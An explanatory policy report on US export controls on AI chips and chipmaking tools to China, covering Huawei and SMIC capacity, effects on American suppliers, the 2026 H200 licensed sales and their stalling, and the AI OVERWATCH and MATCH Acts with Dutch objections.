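SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. To catch up, SMIC would need EUV machines or more and more repeated exposures with DUV machines. Huawei and a state-backed research centre in Shanghai are working on EUV, but Epoch AI does not expect advanced Chinese lithography machines before 2030. In the meantime, Huawei plans to put more silicon into each package. From 2030, it plans to stack layers of processor circuits.

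Which control matters most depends partly on who is right about SMIC. If SemiAnalysis is right, Huawei has more processor dies than it can use, and every additional HBM stack that reaches China goes into a finished chip. The restrictions on tools and spare parts limit production more if the main constraint is SMIC's yields. Epoch AI expects that by 2028, as Chinese HBM production grows, the weakness of each chip will be a larger handicap than the supply of HBM.

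### Did American suppliers find other customers?

An American company that loses a Chinese buyer may suffer little if it can sell the same goods elsewhere. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024, revised February 2025) tested this across many industries in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They identified 732 Chinese organisations on BIS's restricted lists and used a commercial database to find their American suppliers. They compared each supplier with American firms of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China but had no listed customer, using data from three years before the listing to three years after it.

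| Outcome for affected American suppliers | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Share price, by 20 days after the announcement | down 2.5% |
| Revenue | down 8.6% |
| Employees | down 6.6% |
| Investment in buildings and equipment | no significant change |
| Relationships ended with Chinese customers who were not on a list | up 50–75% |
| New Chinese customers | down 60–68% |
| Number of American customers | no significant change |

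The fall in share prices cut the average supplier's market value by $857 million and the combined value of all 156 suppliers by about $130 billion. Banks reduced their term loans to these companies, charged them higher interest and lent for shorter periods, though they left credit lines unchanged.

Crosignani and colleagues found no sign that the suppliers replaced their lost customers with new ones in the United States, Europe or allied Asian countries within three years. The suppliers also cut ties with Chinese firms they were still allowed to supply, probably because they feared that the goods would be passed on or that those firms would be listed next. Part of the cost therefore came from caution and uncertainty, as it did for satellite makers under ITAR.

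The study counts customers, not the size of their orders, so it misses suppliers that made up for lost sales by selling more to an existing buyer. Its results on revenue and jobs also exclude 17 suppliers whose share price fell more after a later listing of the same customer than after the first. The economists report similar but noisier results with those firms included. A 2026 version of the study, which Bonnet and colleagues cite, reaches the same broad conclusions.

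*CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau paper on the 2014 American restrictions on Russia, found a similar spillover. Affected American companies also exported less of other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to Marco Macchiavelli, one of the study's economists, defends the controls by arguing that American firms' position relative to foreign competitors matters more than their profits in any one year. A control that stops every supplier costs American firms revenue but gives no competitor an advantage. This is a fair point about controls that allies share, but it fits tools badly in the years before December 2024, because Japanese and European tool exports to China were soaring. Crosignani and colleagues also found that foreign companies supplying the listed Chinese firms earned more revenue after a listing, especially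 companies from countries allied with the United States.

The effect on American research is less clear. Bonnet and colleagues summarise work by Anwar and colleagues, who found that innovation fell at American suppliers of restricted products. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Andreas Schumacher of CSIS looked at thirty firms and found no negative effect. That sample is small, and since Crosignani and colleagues saw no cut in investment, any damage to research may take longer to appear than the period these studies cover.

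### The forecast of a 37% loss

In July 2020 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2020), which represents American chip companies, cited a Boston Consulting Group forecast to argue against broad controls. The consultants expected American chip firms to lose 37% of their revenue and 18 percentage points of world market share in a full technological break with China. They also calculated that buyers could replace more than 73% of American chips with foreign ones.

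The forecast loss has not happened. American firms had about half of world chip sales in 2024, much as they did in 2020, and the market had grown by more than 40%. This does not disprove the forecast, which assumed a full break that has not happened either. The association put China at nearly a third of its members' sales, so a 37% loss meant losing the entire Chinese market and some business elsewhere. Most ordinary American chips can still go to China, which also remains a major market for the large toolmakers.

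AI chips come closest to a real test. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95%, by its own account, to 55% in 2025, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said it is now zero. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's total output will rise from 4.5 million chips in 2025 to 5.9 million in 2026. Customers elsewhere bought everything it could make. The forecast did not account for the AI boom, and few of the suppliers in the New York Fed study had a similar surge in demand to make up for lost Chinese sales.

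*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025), a report from the pro-industry Washington think tank ITIF, estimates that a complete break with China would cost American firms about $77 billion in sales in the first year. South Korean firms would gain the most, about $21 billion, followed by those in the European Union with $15 billion and Taiwan with $14 billion. Mainland Chinese firms would gain only $9 billion. If that is right, a ban imposed by the United States alone would at first mostly benefit firms in allied economies.

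### Did the controls speed up China's self-sufficiency?

Rhodium Group calls it an "uncomfortable truth" that American controls accelerated China's campaign to build its own supply chain. Chinese state media make the same claim but present it as good news. In Tao's article, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicts that a long halt in Nvidia's shipments would speed up the move to domestic chips.

The usual reply is that China had already decided to build its own chip industry before the controls. It adopted a national plan for the industry in 2014 and set up a state investment fund for it the same year. Made in China 2025, a programme to replace foreign technology in many industries, followed in 2015. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and imposed controls on all of China's advanced chipmaking in 2022. Bonnet and colleagues also think that long-standing industrial policy explains much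 of the recent growth in Chinese production.

A government can want domestic suppliers for years while its factories keep buying better foreign machines. Before the controls, a Chinese chipmaker had no commercial reason to risk its yield on an untried Chinese etching machine. After them, it had to consider that the American machine might arrive without spare parts, or not at all. This gave it a reason to try Chinese suppliers such as Naura. State money could pay for Naura's research but could not so easily bring it demanding customers.

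The best evidence that controls can have this effect comes from the 2007 rule. BIS first proposed restricting 77 product categories but then dropped 18. Liu and colleagues used importers of those 18 as a comparison group, because they faced much the same Chinese policies as importers of the restricted products. Importers of the restricted products raised their research spending by 49% and their patent applications by 41% relative to the comparison group. Their Chinese suppliers of the restricted products filed more than four times as many patents related to those products. The response came mainly from firms that the state did not own, which makes it harder to attribute to government orders.

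The comparison is not perfect, since BIS chose which products to drop partly by how useful they were to the Chinese military, and Beijing may have favoured the same products. A patent also doesn't prove that a firm can build a working machine. The 2007 rule came before China's large chip subsidies, so the comparison shows the effect of controls without those subsidies but not how much controls add when subsidies are in place.

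Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, found that being placed on the Entity List reduced a Chinese company's revenue by 58% and its workforce by 33%, without making it significantly more likely to fail. They also cite four studies in which listed firms did more research or filed more patents. A company that shrinks because it has lost its suppliers can still spend its remaining money on replacing them. But Albertson and colleagues could not observe whether listed firms moved business to new affiliates. If many did, part of the 58% is revenue that moved to those affiliates, and the controls hurt less than the figure suggests.

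*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) estimates that American restrictions cut Chinese patent applications in the affected fields by 5% to 40% in the United States, and by up to 20% at the European and world patent offices. It attributes the drop to Chinese firms losing interest in a shrinking American market. These firms could be filing fewer patents overseas while inventing more for use at home.

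China can become more self-sufficient in AI chips while its computing power falls, but people often confuse the two in public debate. Suppose China buys 95 foreign AI chips and makes 5. A ban then cuts the foreign chips to 10, and domestic production doubles to 10. The domestic share rises from 5% to 50%, but the total falls from 100 chips to 20. A rising Chinese share is therefore a poor measure of whether the controls have failed. The controls have probably led China to make more of its own AI chips and left it with less computing power than it would otherwise have had. In etching and deposition, where Chinese suppliers' tools were already fairly close to usable, the controls may have brought lasting competitors to market years earlier.

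To separate the effect of the controls from that of industrial policy, a researcher would need to know what Chinese factories bought, by type of tool and by production line, before and after each rule. If the controls made the difference, the Chinese share of purchases should have risen sooner and much more for the tools that BIS restricted than for similar tools that it did not. The researcher would also need the dates and amounts of subsidies for each type of tool, and any private instructions to buy Chinese, because Beijing may have directed its money at the tools that Washington had just restricted. Orders for Chinese tools placed while the foreign ones were still available would be especially useful, because they show what industrial policy could achieve without the controls.

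*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) uses language-processing software to link 6.7 million Chinese patents to the research they probably drew on, by year and country. The same method, applied to public data on chipmaking patents alone, could show whether their reliance on American science was already falling before 2019 and whether it fell faster afterwards. It could not show whether the resulting machines work. The most useful figures for that are the yields on Chinese production lines, which SMIC and Huawei have strong reasons to keep secret.

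## Does selling China older chips keep it from building its own?

If export controls push Chinese companies towards Huawei, licensed sales might bring them back to Nvidia. The United States tried this in 2026 with the H200, which is older than Nvidia's best chips but stronger than anything Huawei sells. The results are hard to interpret because the Chinese government kept most of the chips out.

### The case for selling

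Supporters of sales argue that Nvidia's software matters as much as its chips. Developers write AI programs with Nvidia's tools, and moving a program to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting parts of it. Few will do this while they can buy Nvidia chips. Huawei then loses income it could spend on research and also loses customers whose complaints would help it improve its software.

On this view, a ban gives Huawei a protected home market where it can grow strong enough to compete abroad. It also reduces Washington's leverage, since a country that runs its AI on Huawei chips has little to fear from the next American restriction. Some evidence for this view comes from the 2007 export controls, which led Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods to file far more patents.

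Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

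### The case against selling

Opponents reply that Beijing chose self-sufficiency long ago and can tell Chinese companies what to buy. They expect China to import the chips that Huawei cannot yet match and stop once Huawei catches up. In the meantime, Chinese companies would use the imported chips to train their models. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that if Nvidia could sell freely, China would "likely overtake us in the AI arms race" (Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026)). After a classified briefing in April, he and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee (2026) said that the controls had strengthened the American lead.

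Lewis (2026) writes in *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* that the United States has no real way to stop military use of the chips once they are in China.

The two sides disagree most about whether an American sale takes a customer from Huawei. That depends on how many chips Chinese buyers want:

Huawei sales lost = American chips sold + Huawei's output − Chinese demand (or zero, if the result is negative)

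Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese companies want three million chips and Huawei can make one million. If Nvidia sells them another million, supply is still a million short of demand, so Huawei sells everything it makes and China gains a million chips. Huawei starts to lose orders only when the two suppliers together offer more than three million.

In 2026 demand seems to have exceeded supply by a wide margin. Huawei admitted in September that it could not keep up with its orders, and American suppliers applied for licences to send 3.4 million chips to China. Applications can overstate demand, since a buyer who expects to get only part of a request may ask for more than it needs. Even so, Huawei probably would not have lost many orders that year to H200 sales on the scale Washington allowed.

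The supporters' argument is stronger for later years. Once Huawei can make enough chips, it will have to win over developers, and those who have kept using Nvidia's software will be harder to persuade.

### How the January 2026 arrangement works

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the conditions in January. A sale goes through these steps:

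1. **The chip.** Its TPP must be below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The H200 is within both limits, but Nvidia's B300 has more than twice the permitted TPP.
2. **American buyers.** The exporter certifies that the sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States. It also certifies that the chips will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users.
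3. **The volume cap.** Exports of a model to China and Macau may not exceed half of the total computing power of that model shipped for use in the United States since it went on sale.
4. **The customer.** The exporter confirms that neither the buyer nor anyone using the chips remotely is a military user. It describes the buyer's physical security and customer checks, and names any remote users from China and seven other countries. A cloud company may not pass models trained on the chips to users it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees.
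5. **The review.** BIS and other agencies consider the application case by case.
6. **The test.** An independent American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.
7. **The tariff.** The chips come from Taiwan, so the US government charges a 25% import tariff when they arrive for testing.

The chips take this roundabout route largely because of the tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government could not charge Nvidia 25% on sales to China. It taxes the chips as imports instead, which works only if they enter the country. Chips that could have gone directly from Taiwan to China now cross the Pacific twice. Lewis calls the method legally dubious and thinks someone may challenge it in court. She cites an estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think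 tank, that the tariff could raise $6.5 billion, or 0.13% of US tax revenue.

BIS can check some of the conditions more easily than others. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed, and Nvidia's sales records show whether it has stayed within the cap. But BIS relies on the buyer's account of what happens inside a Chinese data centre, and the rule does not say how the agency would verify that account.

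The condition on foundry capacity is also hard to satisfy. Lewis says TSMC could meet only about a third of the demand for its most advanced production, so making more H200s would almost certainly take capacity that someone else wanted. Nvidia could avoid the problem at first by selling from stock, which reportedly stood at 700,000 H200s in January 2026.

### How much computing power could China have gained?

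CNAS estimated that the cap would let China buy up to 900,000 H200 equivalents, counting both Nvidia's chips and AMD's MI325X. That is nearly twice the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre at the time. CNAS averaged several estimates to put Huawei's 2026 output at 390,000 H200 equivalents, less than half of what the cap would allow China to import.

The Huawei figure now looks low, since Epoch AI's later estimate is equivalent to about 880,000 H200s. The comparison depends heavily on which estimate is right and on how many chips actually enter China.

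| American chips entering China | H200 equivalents | Multiple of Huawei's 2026 output (CNAS) | Multiple of Huawei's 2026 output (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the cap allows | 900,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia's stock in January 2026 | 700,000 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| The most that Beijing reportedly planned to admit | 200,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Even on Epoch AI's figure, imports up to the cap would have doubled the supply from Huawei's factories that year. But the cap is a running total since the chip's launch, while Huawei's figure covers one year. As American customers move to newer chips, they will buy fewer H200s, so the cap will hardly rise, but Huawei's output should keep growing.

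The table also leaves out China's other chip designers, which makes the imports look larger in comparison. But it understates how useful an H200 is, because it compares processing speed and not memory.

### What happened to the chips?

China had already turned down one such offer. The Trump administration banned sales of the weaker H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again four months later in return for a 15% fee. Beijing then blocked the chips and told companies to buy Huawei's.

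The American side of the H200 arrangement moved quickly. Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Records that Mast released in November show that BIS granted the licences between December 2025 and May 2026. The licences included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

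Both companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon added some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) also alleges that Nvidia asked to use possible smuggling fronts to help with its sales. Mast is a leading opponent of those sales, and the allegation is not a finding by BIS.

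Far fewer chips reached their buyers.

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Suppliers applied to send to China | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved by May 2026 | 879,868 |
| In storage in Hong Kong in early November | about 600,000 |
| Beijing reportedly planned to admit | fewer than 200,000 |
| Several large internet companies received | about 10,000 each |

The first two rows include AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. The released records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

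The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, followed in August. By then China had its own case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) reports that most were supposed to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

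*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, so Beijing rather than Washington was holding the chips back. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models but should prefer Chinese processors for running them.

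On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

That revenue is hard to reconcile with the stockpile in Hong Kong:

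$2.4 billion ÷ 600,000 = $4,000 per chip

An H200 costs several times as much. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the revenue would account for only 80,000 chips. Earlier sales can't explain the difference if Kessler was right in July that very few chips had arrived. Nvidia may not yet have counted the stored chips as sold, or the sources may have overstated the stockpile. The figure of 600,000 is therefore less certain than Nvidia's revenue.

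### Which side do these events favour?

The events mostly support the opponents' view of Beijing. China's government allowed imports of a few powerful chips for training, where Huawei is weakest, and reserved most of the work of running models for Chinese processors. American permission to sell did not make China dependent on American chips, because Beijing could limit the purchases.

For the same reason, the licensed sales did not bring the large increase in computing power that opponents had feared for 2026. If each of the large internet companies received about 10,000 chips, the sales added little to what Huawei supplied.

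Many Chinese companies still seemed to want Nvidia's chips, much as supporters of sales would expect. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. Reuters also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, at a total list price of over $35 billion. The server prices suggest that buyers could not get enough Nvidia chips, although James's article says that Chinese chips have cornered the market.

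The RTX orders may become a better test of the dependence argument than the H200. If Beijing lets the cards in, Chinese developers will keep using Nvidia's software on much weaker hardware, which is close to what supporters of sales want.

One year of blocked sales cannot show whether steady sales would have weakened Huawei. Washington had banned, allowed, banned and allowed again Nvidia chips within a few years, so Beijing had good reason to doubt that the supply would last. It might have been less determined to replace American chips if the controls had never begun. China may also have refused the H200 partly as a bargaining tactic. Some experts whom Lewis cites think it did so to get access to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

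To measure dependence, researchers would need to know which software Chinese developers use for new projects and how many Huawei orders they cancel when Nvidia chips become available.

### Congress and the AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, soon after Trump's announcement. It would require a licence to export certain AI chips and would make the administration notify Congress of proposed sales to adversaries, much as it does for arms sales. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reports that the draft covered chips at least as capable as the H20. Tom's Hardware instead describes a bill that would let the H20 go to most buyers without a licence. Both versions would cover the H200.

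The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January, Roll Call (2026) reported. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed it and endorsed a post saying that it "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China", according to ArcaMax. His objection has some merit if the president wants to trade chip sales for Chinese concessions, because Beijing would have less reason to make a deal that Congress might block. Supporters of the bill fear that kind of trade.

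On 8 December 2026 negotiators released a version of the annual defence bill that includes the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. The text still had to clear the House Rules Committee and pass final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Because Nvidia's H200 shipments have already stopped, the AI OVERWATCH Act would matter most for any future proposal to sell China a more powerful chip, such as the Blackwell chip that Trump considered before settling on the H200.

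## Why do allied governments not copy the American rules?

When a government stops its companies from selling chipmaking tools to China, those companies lose the revenue immediately. If companies in another country make similar tools and keep selling, they take many of the orders, and the Chinese buyer loses little. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for the others, even if all of them would prefer that China had no supplier.

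### The incentive in numbers

Suppose that countries A and B make competing machines (the numbers are invented). Each earns 3 a year from selling to China. If one stops, the other picks up some of its orders and earns 5. Each country also gains some security when Chinese chip production slows. It values that gain at 5 if both countries stop, but at only 1 if one does, because Chinese factories can still buy from the other. Adding profit and security gives these totals:

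| | B sells | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A sells** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 6, B gets 1 |
| **A stops** | A gets 1, B gets 6 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

A gets more by selling, whatever B does. It gets 6 rather than 5 if B stops, and 3 rather than 1 if B sells. B faces the same choice, so both sell and get 3 each, although each would get 5 if both stopped.

A greater sense of threat could lead both countries to stop selling, but only if each expected the other to stop. If each valued a joint halt at 7, A would stop as long as B did, since selling while B stopped would bring it only 6. But A would still sell if it expected B to sell. CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) describes allies in this position, who share the American concern but do not want to be the first to give up the Chinese market.

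Payments and penalties can also change the choice. With the original numbers, paying more than 2 to each country that stops would make stopping the better option in every case. A penalty of more than 2 for selling would do the same, and if the threat works, it costs nothing because the penalty is never imposed. China can push the other way by threatening countries that stop. Its ambassador to the Netherlands warned that China "won't just swallow this", according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a comparison of allied export controls.

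The payoffs in the table hold only if both governments care a lot about keeping the tools from China. If they valued a joint halt at only 2, they would prefer that both keep selling, which gives each of them 3. They would then have no coordination problem, and a penalty would make them worse off. Much of the current dispute between Washington and The Hague is about which case applies to older tools.

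The number of sellers also matters. Only ASML makes EUV machines, so no rival could take the order when the Netherlands stopped a sale to China in 2019. But ASML and Nikon of Japan both make immersion DUV machines, and several countries make etching and deposition tools. In those markets, each government has to consider whether the others will also restrict sales.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies dealt with this problem through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), founded in 1949. Its members kept common lists of goods that they agreed to withhold from communist countries. A member that wanted an exception for a sale generally had to ask the others, and any of them could block it. A government that held back its own companies therefore knew that a competitor in another member country could not lawfully take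 the order.

Companies could still cheat under CoCom. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for making quieter submarine propellers, but the sale broke a rule that CoCom's members shared.

CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, also keeps common lists, but each member decides for itself whether to license a sale, so no government can block another's exports. New entries need the consent of every member, including Russia. CSIS reports that members can usually add items only once a year and that an addition can take up to three years. The founding document also rules out controls directed "against any state or group of states", so Wassenaar is poorly suited to restrictions on China alone.

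Some members of the Wassenaar Arrangement now coordinate controls outside it, an approach they call "Wassenaar minus one". The United States, Japan and the Netherlands made their own deal on chipmaking tools in 2023. This avoids the Russian veto, but it does not let one country block another's sale, as CoCom did.

### What the four main suppliers control

Allies' rules are looser only partly because their governments lack legal power. CSIS found that most allied governments can control chips and tools without waiting for Wassenaar, but that they also need the will to act and enough staff to enforce the rules.

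The Netherlands relies on a European Union regulation that lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. In June 2023 it used this power to require licences for advanced chipmaking tools. It extended the requirement to more DUV machines in September 2024 and to some measuring and inspection tools in April 2025. Japan used its 1949 foreign trade law to add 23 types of tools to its control list in July 2023.

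South Korea mostly follows the multilateral lists. A separate law requires companies to get approval before transferring certain "national core technologies" abroad, including advanced memory know-how. That law mainly protects Korean industry from competitors and does little to stop a Korean toolmaker from selling machines to China.

Taiwan is outside the Wassenaar Arrangement but applies similar control lists. CSIS calls it a partial exception among American allies because some of its controls on advanced chips cover all of China. When CSIS made its comparison, no allied government had publicly restricted sales to named Chinese AI or chip companies as the United States does. Taiwan did so in June 2025 by adding Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers.

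| Supplier | Main legal basis | What it controls | Important gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EU dual-use regulation and Dutch rules | Advanced lithography and some other tools | No equivalent of the Entity List |
| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | 23 types of tools added in 2023 | Buyer list limited to weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| South Korea | Foreign Trade Act | Mostly items on multilateral lists | Had not matched American tool controls by December 2024 |
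| Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act | Listed goods, and sales to restricted buyers such as Huawei and SMIC | Had not matched American tool controls by December 2024 |

No ally has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so allied controls mostly apply to exports from the allies' own territory. EU countries also have no simple way to restrict a particular company. CSIS explains that they have to use sanctions to do so. A spare part that is not on the Dutch control list can therefore generally go from the Netherlands to SMIC without a Dutch licence, unless rules on military use apply.

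### Machines already in Chinese factories

A ban on new machines does not stop the several hundred DUV machines China already has. These machines need replacement parts, calibration and software updates, much of which comes from the manufacturer. CNAS writes that ASML and other companies have continued to service equipment in China, and that experts expect China would struggle to keep its lithography machines running without this help.

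American and allied restrictions on servicing differ because the American ones apply to people as well as goods. In October 2022, American toolmakers had to withdraw engineers from advanced Chinese factories, while a Dutch or Japanese engineer without American citizenship or residence could continue working there. Most allies have no equivalent of this US-persons rule, according to CSIS. They can control exports of parts and software, but may need new legal powers to stop an engineer from giving advice or adjusting a machine.

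Cutting off service would affect chip production much sooner than a ban on new sales, because it would reduce the output of existing factories. But the governments imposing it would also lose a source of information, because engineers who visit a factory can see roughly how its owner uses the machines.

### Yearly licences for Korean plants

South Korea has a particular reason to be careful. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes memory in Wuxi and Dalian. These plants need American tools and parts, so Washington can pressure both companies without going through Seoul.

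In October 2023 BIS gave the two companies open-ended permission to bring approved American equipment into these plants without a licence for each shipment. In August 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the permission at the end of that year. BIS said it intended to license what the companies needed to run the plants, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology. It then approved their supplies for 2026 under yearly licences.

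The yearly licences keep the plants running but make long-term investment in them riskier. They also let Washington ask for something in return each year, such as Korean controls on tools. But if Seoul adopted those controls, China might retaliate against the same plants.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would set a deadline for negotiations with allies. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced it in April 2026, and senators from both parties introduced a companion bill.

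*Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Representative Baumgartner's office, lists immersion DUV lithography and cryogenic etching machines, which etch at very low temperatures, among the tools that no buyer in China could receive. The office of Senator Ricketts (2026), one of the bill's Senate sponsors, says the original version would also have cut off every factory run by the chipmakers SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC from foreign tools, servicing and technical support.

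The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a milder version of the bill on 22 April. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gives allies more time and changes how the bill identifies factories. The table takes the original bill's allowance for delay from ModernAction, a website that summarises bills.

| | Original bill | Amended text of April 2026 |
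|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Chinese factories covered | All those of five named chipmakers | Those making advanced chips; those of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC if already under American restrictions; those of Chinese toolmakers |
| Servicing of covered tools | Banned | Licence required |

The longest possible wait therefore rises from 240 days to 300. The amended text no longer automatically covers Hua Hong, which mainly makes older chips. It also exempts existing factories in China that foreign companies own and operate, which would protect the Samsung and SK Hynix plants.

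Under the amended text, the process would run as follows:

1. **Day 1:** American officials begin asking allied governments to adopt matching controls.
2. **Day 90:** They finish identifying the "key chokepoint" tools and the Chinese factories to restrict.
3. **Day 120:** They report to Congress on the talks and on any incentives that allies might need.
4. **Day 240:** They either certify that all allied suppliers have matching controls or name those that do not. The Commerce Department must then extend American controls to exports from the named countries.

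A tool counts as a key chokepoint if none of the countries of concern (China, Iran, North Korea and Russia) makes anything comparable to the market leader's product in large numbers. Tools that already face a presumption of denial count automatically. Officials must also consider components such as lasers, optics and DUV light sources. Germany could also come under pressure, because Zeiss makes optics for ASML.

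The bill would let the United States apply the zero threshold for American content and the one-chip test to allied companies' machines. Countries such as the Netherlands and Japan would lose their current exemptions from the foreign direct product rule unless they adopted matching controls. If an ally did so later, the United States could lift its own controls for that country, but would have to restore them if the ally weakened its licensing. The act would expire after five years.

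An ally would not have to copy the American rules word for word, since the text allows other controls with "the same practical effect". For example, a Dutch rule could require licences for every destination, and officials could then refuse applications to export to China. But 240 days would be very little time for a government that needed a new law to control servicing.

### Would a ban help Chinese toolmakers?

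CNAS supports the bill because a smuggled AI chip wears out or becomes obsolete after a few years, whereas chipmaking tools such as lithography machines can produce new chips for much longer. CNAS also argues that an American threat would help allies to act together. It accepts that the threat would damage relations with them but thinks the damage is justified.

ASML has repeatedly called the bill a bad idea and warned that a ban would speed up the development of Chinese chipmaking tools, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Taiwanese trade publication Digitimes. ASML has an interest in opposing a ban, but the Chinese response to the 2007 American restrictions makes its argument plausible. A ban by every supplying country would also leave Chinese factories with no foreign alternative.

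CNAS replies that sales also help China build its own tools, because Chinese engineers learn from imported machines and the people who service them. This effect seems weak in lithography, since China has imported the machines for many years and still has no commercially competitive supplier. The lack of a domestic supplier also weakens ASML's argument, because a Chinese factory that lost its DUV supplier would have no domestic replacement for some years. ASML's argument is stronger for etching and deposition, where Chinese companies are much closer to foreign ones. The bill partly allows for this by focusing on tools that China cannot yet match, although it also covers tools already under strict control.

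ASML's potential losses are uncertain. China provides about a fifth of its revenue this year. The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that the bill could threaten €5 billion to €7 billion of sales, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026), an Associated Press report. That is 15% to 21% of ASML's 2025 sales of €32.7 billion. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the amount at risk at up to $9 billion.

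Morningstar added that ASML could redirect most of the demand because so many other customers want its machines. If that is right, the AI boom has made it cheaper for the Netherlands to align with the United States. But the boom may end before the controls do, and Chinese factories that make older chips may want different models from the ones other customers are waiting for.

### Europe's objections

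The Dutch government opposed the MATCH Act more openly as the bill moved closer to becoming law. In mid-November it called the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the restrictions went "too far" because they also covered technology that cannot make AI chips. He said the Netherlands would try to stop the act from taking effect even if Congress passed it (Xinhua, *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act*, 2026).

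Sjoerdsma objects both to the United States deciding Dutch policy and to what is on the American list. *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that he told parliament the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it". A Dutch government could hold this view even if it agreed with every item on the list. His second objection is that restricting tools useful only for car or appliance chips loses the Netherlands revenue for little gain in security. This objection does not apply to every immersion DUV machine, because factories can use many of them to make fairly advanced chips.

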